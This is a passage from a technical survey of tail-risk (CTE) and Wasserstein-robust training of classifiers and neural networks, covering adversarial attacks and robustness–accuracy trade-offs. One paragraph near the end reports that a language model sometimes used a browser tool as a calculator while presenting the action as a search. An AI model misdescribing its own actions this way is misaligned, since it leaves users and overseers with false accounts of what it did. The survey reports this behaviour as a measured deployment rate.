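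With the CTE in place of the mean, the smallest possible k is ‖w‖\*/α, so training minimises ‖w‖\* subject to a sample CTE of at most τ. The factor 1/α still affects the reported fragility but no longer affects which classifier is chosen. In the ten-point example with α = 0.2, C has a CTE of 0.3 and a fragility of 10, and D has a CTE of 0.8 and a fragility of 5. Only C meets a target of τ = 0.5. Both meet a target of τ = 1, and D is then chosen because its fragility is lower.

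Cui and colleagues turn the idea into a measure of a trained classifier, the Fragility Index. They take a random positive case and a random negative case and define the ranking error as the negative case's predicted probability of being positive minus the positive case's. A large positive value is a confident mistake. The index is the smallest k for which the mean ranking error stays below τ + kD(Q, Q̂) for every distribution Q of such pairs, where Q̂ is their distribution in the data and D is a divergence or distance. With the KL divergence and R for the ranking error, it solves

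$$k\,\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{R/k}\big]=\tau,$$

provided that τ lies between the mean and the largest value of R. If the mean already exceeds τ, the index is infinite.

In the earlier example, two equally accurate classifiers gave the wrong class a probability of 0.7 and 0.8, respectively. At τ = 0, the index is 0.073 for the first and 0.163 for the second, although both rank three of the four possible pairs correctly. The index also bounds the share of pairs with a ranking error of θ or more by exp(−(θ − τ)/k), which is 4.7% for the second classifier at τ = 0 and θ = 0.5. Like the CTE, the index gives large errors extra weight, but it does not use a tail fraction.

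For training, Cui and colleagues return to an ordinary loss and set τ 5%, 10% or 15% above the loss that ERM achieves. "Ten percent worse than the best fit" is easier to discuss with a doctor than a Wasserstein distance. However, they choose the percentage by cross-validation, so a shift that is absent from the data can't influence the choice.

They tested the method on records of 918 patients, predicting heart disease after flipping some of the training labels. Across 100 random splits, the method's accuracy was close to ERM's and its index was generally lower, with the Wasserstein version lowest. They then simulated a clinic that refers uncertain cases to a doctor, with 20% of the training labels flipped. The KL and Wasserstein versions both had lower average costs than ERM at every combination of error costs. In tests with more than two classes, though, the Wasserstein version could underfit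 when many labels were wrong.

They also added a related penalty to the last layer of an image network and compared it with ERM on nine sets of medical images, averaging ten runs on each. The index fell on eight of the nine, from 0.253 to 0.184 on breast ultrasound images and from 2.42 to 1.65 on retinal images. Accuracy rose on seven, usually by about a percentage point or less. But the area under the ROC curve (for two classes, the share of positive–negative pairs ranked correctly) fell on eight of the nine. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, it fell from 0.956 to 0.934, and the network made fewer very confident ranking mistakes but more overall. Training took 43% more passes through the data on average.

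## Training and testing neural networks

A norm penalty can replace the Wasserstein ball for a linear classifier because the score is equally sensitive to movement everywhere. A network's score is steep around some inputs and flat around others, so the increase in loss depends on which example moves and where. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, note that replacing the ball with a penalty works only for a limited class of convex losses. For networks, they return to the duality formula and search numerically for the worst input near each training example.

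### The robust loss of one example

Their experiments keep labels fixed and charge for squared Euclidean distance, which corresponds to p = 2. With a price λ per unit of squared distance, the robust loss of the i-th example is

$$\varphi_i=\max_x\big\{\ell(x,y_i)-\lambda\|x-x_i\|_2^2\big\}.$$

Sinha and colleagues fix λ rather than the radius and minimise the average of the φ_i. They then calculate the radius as the root-mean-square distance between the examples and their worst inputs.

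The same search works for the CTE, where the excess over the threshold t replaces the loss:

$$\max_x\big\{(\ell(x,y_i)-t)_+-\lambda\|x-x_i\|_2^2\big\}=(\varphi_i-t)_+.$$

If some move leaves a positive excess after paying for the distance, the best one is worth φ_i − t. Otherwise the adversary leaves the example where it is, for a value of zero. The search can therefore ignore t, which helps because (ℓ − t)₊ is flat below the threshold and gradient ascent on it would never leave the starting point. Substituting this into the order-2 duality formula gives

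$$\text{worst-case CTE}=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\frac{\lambda\varepsilon^2}{\alpha}+\mathrm{CTE}_\alpha(\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_N)\Big\}.$$

### One training step

To train on this objective at a chosen radius, one repeats four operations on small batches of examples:

1. Starting from each x_i, take several gradient steps uphill on ℓ(x, y_i) − λ‖x − x_i‖². The end point is the perturbed input x̂_i, and the value there is φ_i. Sinha and colleagues take 15 steps.
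2. Raise t if more than a fraction α of the batch has φ_i above t, and lower it if less than α does.
3. Add up the squared distances moved by the examples above t and divide by the batch size. Raise λ if the result exceeds ε², and lower it otherwise.
4. Update the weights with the gradient of ℓ(x̂_i, y_i) for the examples above t, counting each 1/α times as much as in ordinary training.

Suppose t = 0.8 and λ = 1. An example with a loss of 0.5 moves by 0.5 to an input where its loss is 1.4, so φ = 1.4 − 0.25 = 1.15 and it enters the tail. Another example has a loss of 0.7 but lies in a flat region, where the best move gives φ = 0.72, so it stays out of the tail. The robust tail can therefore contain a fragile example and omit one with a higher original loss. If the batch has 20 examples and two have φ above t after moving by 0.5 and 0.3, the third operation gives (0.25 + 0.09)/20 = 0.017.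 With ε = 0.1 the limit is 0.01, so λ rises.

### When the search is reliable

Let S be the maximum rate at which the slope of the loss can change with the input. When λ exceeds S, the penalty makes the function being maximized curve downward everywhere, so gradient ascent quickly approaches its single peak. Under this condition, Sinha and colleagues prove that training on the average robust loss approaches a stationary point, which need not be a global minimum. After T steps, the average squared gradient is of order 1/√T, the usual rate for nonconvex training, plus a fixed error from stopping each gradient ascent early.

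The result about the search applies unchanged to the CTE, but the convergence theorem does not, because it assumes a smooth objective and a fixed λ, and (φ_i − t)₊ has a kink at the threshold.

A large λ also means a small radius. With a large fixed ε, the third operation may push λ below S, and the search can then stop at a lower peak and understate φ_i. ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, have no finite S because the slope jumps at zero. Finding their worst inputs exactly is NP-hard, so Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth alternatives such as exponential linear units. On two-dimensional data with one class surrounding the other, their method learned a symmetric boundary with exponential linear units and a lopsided one with ReLUs.

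They also trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with λ of about 0.37. The search problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training examples. Their network resisted small attacks at least as well as networks trained with other adversarial methods, but did worse against large ones. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM.

Duality also provides a certificate. For any λ, the worst-case average loss is at most λε² + (1/N)Σφ_i, and the worst-case CTE is at most λε²/α + CTE_α(φ). Both bounds hold for the ball around the sample used to compute the φ_i, and that sample can be a test set. Extending the average-loss bound to the unknown true distribution adds a statistical term, which Sinha and colleagues omit from their plots and concede may be too large for security-critical use. The certificate also requires the search to have found the true maximum, so it isn't valid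 for a ReLU network with an approximate search.

### Estimating the tail from a batch

With α = 0.01, a batch of 64 examples contains 0.64 tail examples on average, and 53% of batches contain none. Those batches don't change the weights, and a tail example in any other batch has 100 times its ordinary influence. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019) reports that stochastic CTE training fails, especially on deep networks, and gives this high variance as a likely reason. The Wasserstein search adds more computation because it must be run on every example to determine which ones are in the tail. At 15 steps per search, training computes about 1,500 input gradients for every example that changes the weights.

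Another option is to compute the CTE of each batch separately instead of keeping a running threshold. Like any sample CTE, this estimate is too low on average, especially for small batches. If losses are uniform between 0 and 1 and αn is a whole number, a batch of n examples gives an estimate that is too low by (1 − α)/(2(n + 1)) on average. At α = 0.05, this bias is 0.023 for n = 20 and 0.002 for n = 200. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that the bias shrinks like 1/n, whatever the value of α, if the quantiles of the loss change at a bounded rate. The zero-one loss violates this condition because its quantiles jump from 0 to 1. Sharing a single t across all batches avoids the bias but still leaves most examples without a gradient.

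Adaptive sampling draws hard examples more often. The method in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* starts by minimising the mean and gradually shifts its sampling towards the tail until it minimises the CTE. It works with standard optimisers. Asness, Keith and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk*, take their sampling probabilities from the dual form of the CTE, which caps each example's weight at 1/(αN). The exact dual weights are zero outside the tail, so a sampler that used them early could settle on the wrong tail and never revisit the other examples. Their update concentrates on the tail while keeping every probability strictly between zero and the cap. They claim better performance than other stochastic methods, but they prove convergence only for convex objectives, and their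 tests are on portfolios, support vector machines and structural design.

Smoothing replaces (ℓ − t)₊ with a smooth curve, such as h ln(1 + e^((ℓ−t)/h)), so examples just below the threshold also have some influence. A larger h makes the objective smoother but less accurate. Soma and Yoshida state that smoothing raises the CTE by at most h, but they overlook the division by α. If all losses are equal and α = 0.01, the increase is 5.6h.

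Meng and Gower (2023), in *A Model-Based Method for Minimizing CVaR and Beyond*, change the step itself. Suppose α = 0.05, an example's loss is 1.1, t is 1, the gradient has length 2 and the step size is 0.1. The ordinary step multiplies the gradient by 1/α = 20. To first order, this lowers the loss by 8, although the loss was only 0.1 above the threshold, and it raises t to 2.9. Meng and Gower approximate the loss by a straight line but keep the cut-off at zero, and then solve for the best step. The multiplier becomes

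$$\min\Big\{\frac1\alpha,\ \frac{(\ell-t+s_t)_+}{s_w\|\nabla\ell\|_2^2+s_t}\Big\},$$

where s_w and s_t are the step sizes for the weights and the threshold. Here it equals 0.4, and the predicted loss and the new threshold meet at 0.94. Each step costs about as much as an ordinary one. In tests on linear models at α = 0.05, the method tolerated a much wider range of step sizes with squared and logistic losses, though hardly any wider with absolute loss. With careful tuning, the ordinary method could reach similar results. Meng and Gower leave neural networks to future work.

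### Both at once

Very little published work trains networks on both tail risk and Wasserstein perturbations, and searches of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no classifier network trained this way. Al Taha and Bitar combine the two, but only for affine estimators, and they suggest neural networks as a direction for later research. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trains networks with a CTE, but takes the tail over random perturbations of each input rather than over the cases in the data. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) is part of the work on Wasserstein perturbations.

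*Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) uses a related method in finance. It trains networks to offset financial risk, using adversarial examples and a convex risk measure (the CTE is one such measure). Each update involves 20 extra rounds of perturbation, and training takes about ten times as much computation as usual. For classifiers, the four-part step above follows from the theory, but no published test has measured its accuracy, and the evidence for its components comes from separate experiments.

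### Measuring the worst-case error rate

An attack on a trained network looks for a misclassified input near each test example but may miss the closest one. The distances it finds are never shorter than the true minimum distances, so it can underestimate how much mass the adversary can move across the boundary within its budget. Any attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error rate, and so an upper bound on robust accuracy, which is one minus that rate.

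The bound can be very loose. Le and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that classifies 84.6% of unaltered images correctly. An earlier Wasserstein attack, which sends all of an example's mass to one destination, reduced its accuracy to 46.7% at p = 2. When they added more candidate inputs from the same attack and divided the mass among them optimally, accuracy fell to 31.4%. With candidates from their own search, it fell to 25.2%.

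Their search follows one path for each of the highest-scoring wrong labels. Each path takes up to 16 steps of length ε/4, each in the direction that most increases the wrong label's score relative to the right one's. Once the prediction becomes wrong, the search halves the last step eight times to locate the boundary. It keeps the closest misclassified point from all the paths. A linear program then allocates the mass within the budget, as in the knapsack problem.

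The attack radius, in the maximum norm, is 8/255 of the pixel range for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For one network per dataset, the lowest accuracies under any of the attacks were as follows.

| | No attack | p = ∞ | p = 2 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 55.5% | 25.2% | 12.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.5% | 27.7% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
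| ImageNet | 52.9% | 25.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

A network can keep most of its accuracy when each image has its own limit ε but lose nearly all of it when the images share a budget of the same ε. Part of the drop occurs because a given ε allows much larger movements at low p, so the table's columns don't represent equally plausible attacks. Every error rate under attack is above 40%, so the worst-case zero-one CTE is 1 for any α up to 0.4 and can't distinguish these networks at those levels.

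Le and colleagues tested 18 networks in all, 10 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on each of the other datasets. Mean accuracies at p = 2 were:

| | New search | Best of four other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 29.5% | 33.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.1% | 13.5% |
| ImageNet | 17.7% | 24.5% |

The new search isn't always the strongest attack. At p = 1, another attack did slightly better on CIFAR-100, lowering mean accuracy to 2.4% compared with 2.8%, and at p = ∞ established attacks generally found more errors. AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, gave the lowest accuracies in the p = ∞ column above, but it took 104 minutes on the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 4 minutes for the new search. Since each result is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, a tester can run several attacks and keep the lowest accuracy.

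An upper bound on the worst-case error rate requires a certificate, which is a valid upper bound on the worst-case mean cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, on every misclassified example, so dividing the certificate by ln 2 bounds the error rate. A certificate of 0.2 would limit the worst-case error rate to 29%.

### Ranking networks by cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is less suitable for deciding which of two networks is more robust. The first theorem of Le and colleagues shows that only the zero-one loss, up to scale and a constant for each label, always ranks classifiers by their worst-case error rate. Suppose a loss is lower when a correct prediction is more confident, and compare a classifier that is very confident but wrong on a tiny share of cases with one that is always right, but only by a small margin. If that share is small enough, the first classifier has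 the lower average loss despite its higher error rate.

Their second theorem shows that the reversal can be almost as large as possible at every positive radius. In an example with ten classes and a single data point, the first classifier is right and nearly certain everywhere except at one input, where it splits its probability equally between the right class and a wrong one, which counts as an error. That input is at a distance where the budget can move at most 99% of the mass to it. The worst-case error rate is therefore 99%, but the worst-case cross-entropy is only about 0.99 × ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The second classifier gives the right class slightly more than one tenth everywhere and each other class slightly less. It never makes an error on this label, yet its cross-entropy is about 2.30.

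Both theorems allow all measurable scoring functions, a class that includes practically any rule for assigning scores, even if the scores change abruptly. The theorems rule out a general guarantee for cross-entropy, but they don't show that training produces networks like the first classifier.

Le and colleagues looked for this misranking in trained networks by comparing one CIFAR-10 network with eight others. On the full test set, they highlight one of the eight, which had both higher robust accuracy and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the reference network at p = 1, 2 and ∞. For each pair, they then found an image on which the network with the lower cross-entropy was wrong and the other was right, even under attack. These images show that extreme reversals occur with trained networks, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because they were chosen to show the effect. The comparisons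 also use values found by attacks instead of exact worst cases. Misranking therefore happens in practice, but one pair on a full test set is little evidence that it is common. Le and colleagues recommend using surrogate losses to find candidate inputs and counting actual errors when allocating the mass.

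## What robustness costs in average accuracy

The cost of robust training is the robust classifier's average loss minus the lowest average loss that any candidate classifier can reach on the same distribution. Writing R(w) for the average loss under P and w_r for the robust weights (and leaving out b),

$$\text{cost}=R(w_r)-\min_w R(w).$$

The robust classifier's average loss can't be lower than the minimum among the candidate classifiers, because the robust classifier is one of them. With the zero-one loss, the difference between the two losses is the drop in average accuracy, in percentage points.

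ERM minimizes average training loss, so a robust classifier can at best equal it on the training sample. On test data, ERM can do worse than a robust classifier because it has partly fitted noise in the training sample. Suppose the lowest attainable error rate is 5%, ERM has 8% and a robust classifier has 7%. The robust classifier's error rate is then two points above the minimum but one point below ERM's. Most experiments report only the comparison with ERM, which combines the loss in accuracy from optimizing a different objective with the gain from less overfitting.

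The formula for the worst-case CTE gives a simple upper limit on the cost. Let w° be the classifier with the lowest average loss. For a linear classifier with hinge loss and fixed labels, the robust classifier's average loss is at most its own worst-case CTE, which is at most the worst-case CTE of w°. Therefore

$$\text{cost}\ \le\ \big[\mathrm{CTE}_\alpha(w^\circ)-R(w^\circ)\big]+\frac{\varepsilon\,\|w^\circ\|_*}{\alpha}.$$

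The bracketed expression comes from the tail criterion, and the last term comes from the Wasserstein ball. For C and D at α = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.81, but choosing C over D lowers average accuracy by only 0.06.

### How α and ε raise the average loss

A smaller α makes training accept higher losses on typical cases to reduce the losses on hard ones. In the earlier example, the inputs carry no information and 90% of cases are +1, so the classifier only has to choose a probability of +1. With cross-entropy, the results are:

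| Training α | Probability of +1 | Loss on +1 cases | Loss on −1 cases | Mean loss | CTE at α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.325 | 0.984 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.362 | 0.778 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.551 | 0.673 |

Training at α = 0.25 raises mean loss by 0.226. It doesn't change accuracy, because all three classifiers predict +1 for everyone and are wrong 10% of the time. A report that gives only accuracy would miss the increase in loss, and one that gives only cross-entropy might exaggerate the harm to someone who uses only the predicted labels.

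A larger ε shrinks the weights. Let T₁ and T₂ be the sample CTEs of the classifiers that training selects under penalties c₁ < c₂ on the norm, and let n₁ and n₂ be their norms. Each classifier is optimal for its own penalty, so

$$T_1+c_1n_1\le T_2+c_1n_2,\qquad T_2+c_2n_2\le T_1+c_2n_1.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives (c₂ − c₁)(n₂ − n₁) ≤ 0, so n₂ can't exceed n₁. The first inequality then gives T₁ ≤ T₂. Raising the penalty therefore never lowers the unpenalised objective on the training sample.

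At α = 1 that objective is the mean loss. At smaller α it is the CTE, and the mean loss can move in the opposite direction. With α = 0.2, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.2 changes the choice from C to D, which increases the sample CTE from 0.30 to 0.80 but reduces the mean loss from 0.30 to 0.24.

The trained classifier becomes constant when the Wasserstein radius ε is large enough. Suppose every training input lies within distance r of some point c, and replace the score w·x + b with the constant w·c + b. No score changes by more than r‖w‖\*, so the CTE of the hinge loss rises by at most r‖w‖\*, while the penalty ε‖w‖\*/α drops to zero. The constant is therefore better whenever ε exceeds αr. For r = 2 and α = 0.05, the classifier is constant for every ε above 0.1, and possibly for some smaller ε. If each class makes up at least a fraction α of the sample, the best constant score is zero, which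 favors neither class.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Tsipras and colleagues (2018) are a standard reference for the view that robustness reduces accuracy. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) cites them and several later papers for the claim that adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Robustness can lower average accuracy even when the distribution is known exactly. Suppose two classes are equally common and all features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. One strong feature has mean 1 for +1 cases and −1 for −1 cases, and 100 weak features have means of 0.2 and −0.2. The best classifier combines them all and has an error rate of 1.3%. If an adversary can move every feature by 0.2, the weak features lose their average signal and this classifier's error rate rises to 36%. The best linear classifier against that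 adversary uses only the strong feature. Its error rate is 21% under attack and 15.9% on unaltered data, which is 14.6 points higher than the first classifier's error rate on unaltered data. More data cannot reduce this difference.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* studies the same question for order-2 balls, assuming unlimited data and computing power. In linear regression with squared error, the trade-off persists. If the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, the robust solution is a shrunken copy of the true weights. With true weights of length 1, a noise variance of 1 and ε = 0.5, it has a mean squared error of 1.33 and a worst-case error of 1.87, while the ordinary solution has 1.00 and 2.25. Above a radius of about 0.71, the robust weights are all zero. The paper also considers networks with 250 to 1,000 fixed random features and only the last layer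 trained. Wider networks have lower ordinary and worst-case errors, but the range of trade-offs between the two doesn't shrink. (This part uses an approximation for small ε.)

In classification, the trade-off can disappear. Suppose the two classes are normally distributed with uncorrelated features of equal variance, the classifier has no intercept, and the ball uses Euclidean distance. Each case's signed distance from the boundary then has the same variance for every classifier, so the classifier with the largest mean distance has both the lowest error rate and the lowest worst-case error rate. In the example with 100 weak features, using them all would therefore be best at any Euclidean radius. The loss of average accuracy in that example came from measuring distance in the maximum norm, which lets the adversary move every feature by the full radius at once.

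Allowing an intercept brings the trade-off back when the classes are unequal in size. Robey and colleagues quote the optimal robust classifier for this case from Dobriban and colleagues (2020). It shrinks the weights but keeps the intercept, so it predicts the common class more often. Suppose 10% of cases are +1, the class means are 1 and −1 on a single feature with variance 1, and each input can move by 0.5. The ordinary classifier has an error rate of 7.0% without an attack and 12.2% under attack, while the robust one has 8.9% and 9.9%. Without an attack, the robust classifier's overall error is only 1.9 points higher, but it misses 88% of the rare class, compared with 54% for the ordinary classifier.

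The opposing view is that much of the measured loss in average accuracy comes from limited data or poor training. According to *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, Tsipras and colleagues themselves observed that adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy when training data are very scarce, and Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) argued that extra unlabelled data can lessen the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy.

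The experiments of Robey and colleagues support part of this view. They compared five adversarial training methods on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 8/255. ERM classified 94.4% of unaltered images correctly, and the five methods scored between 80.7% and 93.9%. DALE, which had the highest score of the five, also classified 52.0% of attacked images correctly, compared with 44.9% for PGD, the standard method. PGD's robustness therefore did not require its loss of 3.3 points on unaltered images.

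The drop in average accuracy also depends on the task. PGD lowered it by 10 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 0.2 points on MNIST, where accuracy under attack was 94.5%. These results date from 2022, so they don't show how much today's best methods lower average accuracy. The calculations with normal distributions prove that some drops are unavoidable for a given ball, but the gap between one robust network and one ERM network is a poor estimate of the unavoidable drop.

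### Head-to-head comparisons

Huang compared a standard support vector machine with one that minimises the tail of the hinge loss and one that minimises the worst-case mean over an order-1 ball. The data were two normal clouds whose parameters Huang chose, so we can calculate the highest attainable accuracy, 98.04%, and from it the cost of each method in percentage points:

| Training points | Standard | Tail, α = 0.1 | Tail, α = 0.01 | Ball, ε = 0.001 | Ball, ε = 0.1 |
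|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.73 | 3.84 | 4.04 | 2.88 | 4.46 |
| 50 | 1.13 | 2.02 | 3.53 | 1.02 | 0.38 |
| 500 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 4.15 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The better radius depended on the sample size. With ten training points, ε = 0.001 reduced the standard machine's accuracy loss by 0.85 points, while ε = 0.1 increased it. With 50 training points, ε = 0.1 removed about two thirds of the loss. With 500, there was almost no room for improvement.

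The results for the tail criterion fit the collapse of the hinge loss described earlier. The lowest possible mean hinge loss for this distribution is about 0.05. At α = 0.1, above that value, minimising the tail criterion should return essentially the ERM classifier, and with 500 points the two accuracies agree to two decimals. At α = 0.01, below it, the minimisation should return weights of zero, so the 93.9% accuracy probably depends on small numerical errors in the solution.

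With the Wasserstein ball, accuracy fell sharply between ε = 0.1 and ε = 1. Huang attributes this to moving too far from the true distribution. The printed code suggests a more specific cause. It sets the cost of changing a label to 1, so at ε = 1 the adversary can flip every label, and the optimal weights are zero.

When Huang replaced 20% of the data with a cluster of randomly labelled points, the tail machine with α = 0.1 fell to 62.2% accuracy at 500 training points, while the standard machine had 85.4% and the Wasserstein-ball machine with ε = 0.1 had 86.8%. Huang didn't measure tail losses, so the experiments show how each method affects average accuracy but not whether it reduces tail losses.

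Ibrahim and colleagues tested their multiclass machine on AI4I, a machine-fault dataset. They trained on 300 cases, of which 92.5% were healthy, and tested on 200 cases spread evenly over the classes. Mean accuracy over 50 repetitions was:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Multiclass machine with Wasserstein ball | 67.3% |
| One-against-the-rest machines with Wasserstein ball | 60.4% |
| Multiclass machine with norm penalty | 69.4% |
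| Logistic regression with norm penalty | 69.7% |

The new machine handled the imbalance much better than the one-against-the-rest version but did slightly worse than machines with ordinary penalties. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the labels were nearly certain, so allowing for label changes was too cautious. They report each method's best test result over all its settings. The new machine did worse even though its 20 combinations of ε and κ gave it more chances for a lucky result than a penalty with one setting. On four more balanced datasets, the linear version differed from its penalised counterpart by between −0.1 and +0.9 points. The AI4I comparison does not measure cost as defined here, because the test set has different class proportions from the training set.

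The electricity-price forecasts of Al Taha and Bitar are the closest test of combining the tail criterion with the ball, although the task is not classification. Al Taha and Bitar don't report average errors, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost on ordinary days. For the forecasts they plot, they chose each method's radius (0.026 for the CTE and 0.015 for the mean) by the method's CTE on the test month. That is fine for an illustration, but it doesn't show how either method would perform with a radius chosen in advance.

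None of these studies compares ERM, the CTE, the Wasserstein ball and their combination on the same classification data while measuring both average and tail performance. The best evidence on the trade-off still comes from the experiments with groups. On CelebA, for instance, the CTE training of Zhai and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points and lowered average accuracy by 12.2 points.

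### Objectives between the average and the worst case

A simple compromise is to mix the mean and the CTE:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\lambda\,\mathrm{CTE}_\alpha[\ell],\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

With λ = 0.2 and α = 0.05, each case in the tail counts 0.8 + 0.2/0.05 = 4.8 times as much as it does under ERM, and each case outside it counts 0.8 times as much. The CTE alone would use 20 and 0, so mixing keeps every case in the training signal. Over an order-1 ball, the mixture also reduces the norm penalty, which becomes

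$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|_*\Big(1-\lambda+\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\Big).$$

At α = 0.2, the mixture ranks C above D when λ exceeds 0.11 without a Wasserstein ball, or 0.31 with a ball of radius ε = 0.05. With the zero-one loss, mixing breaks ties among classifiers with a CTE of 1, but it still ranks classifiers by their error rates.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* instead mixes the ordinary and worst-case averages. In the regression example, weighting them equally gives a mean squared error of 1.09, which is 0.09 higher than the ordinary solution's, and a worst-case error of 1.94, which is 0.31 lower. The fully robust solution raises the mean squared error by another 0.24 and lowers the worst-case error by only another 0.08, so the compromise is attractive unless only the worst case matters.

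Probabilistic robustness weakens the requirement that a classifier withstand every allowed perturbation. Robey and colleagues draw random perturbations within the allowed limit and count an input as an error only if the classifier misclassifies it under more than a fraction ρ of them. To train a network, they compute the CTE of each input's loss over random perturbations, at tail fraction ρ, and average the results over inputs. This method, which also appears in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, gives no extra weight to the inputs the classifier handles worst.

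In the model with normal distributions, the gap from the best ordinary error rate shrinks like 1/√d as the number of features d grows for any fixed ρ > 0, but it doesn't vanish at ρ = 0. The gap shrinks because the robustness requirement weakens as d grows. A random perturbation of length ε moves the input only about ε/√d in any particular direction. With 3,072 features, the number in a CIFAR image, and ρ = 0.01, the classifier only has to withstand a move of about 0.04ε towards its boundary.

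The CIFAR-10 accuracies show the same thing:

| | Unaltered images | Under attack | Right on at least 99% of random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| Tilted risk | 93.2% | 8.9% | 76.5% |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| Adversarial training (DALE) | 84.8% | 50.0% | 82.9% |
| Probabilistic robustness | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

Probabilistic training loses little ordinary accuracy and is the best of the five methods against random noise, but it does not protect against an adversary who searches for the worst perturbation.

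### Reading a frontier

One can see the trade-off for a particular problem by training classifiers with many settings and plotting each one's average loss against its CTE on the same held-out data. The CTE should be measured at the same α for every classifier, even if the training α varies. The classifiers that no other classifier beats on both measures form the frontier.

The slope between neighbouring points shows how much the CTE falls for each unit increase in average loss. In the table of cross-entropy losses above, the CTE falls by 5.6 per unit between ERM and training at α = 0.5, but by only 0.55 per unit between α = 0.5 and α = 0.25. A user with a maximum acceptable average loss should choose the point with the lowest CTE among those within that limit.

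Varying the weight in a mixed objective may not find every point on the tradeoff curve between average loss and CTE. Suppose three classifiers have average losses of 0.10, 0.16 and 0.20 and CTEs of 1.00, 0.70 and 0.30. No classifier beats another on both measures, but whatever the weights, the first or third has a lower weighted sum than the second. If the average loss may not exceed 0.17, the second is the best choice. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* traces its classification frontier with weighted sums because it treats the zero-one loss as convex in the classifier's weights. That loss is not convex, so the curve may have gaps.

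Which methods are on the frontier also depends on which bad cases the vertical axis measures. On CIFAR-10, ERM is more accurate than probabilistic training on both unaltered and attacked images, so probabilistic training is off the frontier when the vertical axis shows accuracy under attack. When the axis shows accuracy under random perturbations instead, probabilistic training is on the frontier and both adversarial methods are off it. Small vertical differences may be unreliable, because with 10,000 test cases and α = 0.01, each CTE is an average over only 100 cases.

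## Why the worst cases matter for reliability

Whether better tail performance is worth a loss of average accuracy depends on how much the worst cases matter. The usual argument that they matter a great deal makes five claims:

1. Some failures cost far more than others.
2. Average loss can stay low while failures concentrate on a few people or situations.
3. A system that people use very often fails often in absolute numbers, even at a low failure rate.
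4. Small changes in the data can multiply failures.
5. An upper bound on the worst-case CTE limits these failures.

The claims about the problem hold up fairly well. A precise version of the claim about the bound is true, but it covers fewer kinds of failure than the argument requires.

### Unequal costs

A missed tumour can be fatal, while a false alarm usually leads to another scan. It is not obvious why this difference in harm calls for a tail criterion, since minimising expected harm already accounts for it. If a missed tumour is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, a clinic can minimise expected harm without choosing a tail fraction, by ordering a follow-up whenever the probability of a tumour exceeds 1/101, or about 1%.

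Cui and colleagues object that an expected error is risk-neutral and so doesn't penalise rare catastrophes. But if the costs are measured correctly, an expectation already counts one loss of 10,000 as much as ten thousand losses of 1. So minimising expected cost is enough when people know the costs and the distribution, and accept that small gains for many can offset a large loss for a few. If they don't know the distribution, they can minimise the worst-case expected cost over a Wasserstein ball, still with α = 1. A smaller α needs a different justification, such as that the people who bear the large losses are often not the ones who receive the small gains.

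### Failures that an average hides

On CelebA, Zhai and colleagues' ERM network was 95.0% accurate overall but only 53.9% accurate on its worst group. If that was the smallest group, with 0.8% of the data, its errors added less than 0.4 percentage points to the overall error rate.

A rare behaviour can be just as hard to see. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 responses in the later model GPT-5.4. At about one response in 2,800, the behaviour is too rare to affect any average score, but it still occurs about 352 times in every million responses.

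The CTE limits a group's mean loss, even if nobody has identified the group. If a group makes up at least a fraction α of cases, its mean loss can't exceed the CTE, because no set that large has a higher mean loss than the worst fraction α. Zhai and colleagues cite a related proof from 2018 for divergence balls. For a smaller group with share g and non-negative losses, the limit rises to (α/g) times the CTE. With α = 5%, a group that makes up 1% of cases can have a mean loss up to five times the CTE.

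However, the zero-one CTE for a given error rate, such as 2%, is the same whether the errors fall on random people or always on the same ones.

### Use at scale

If each use fails independently with probability q, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

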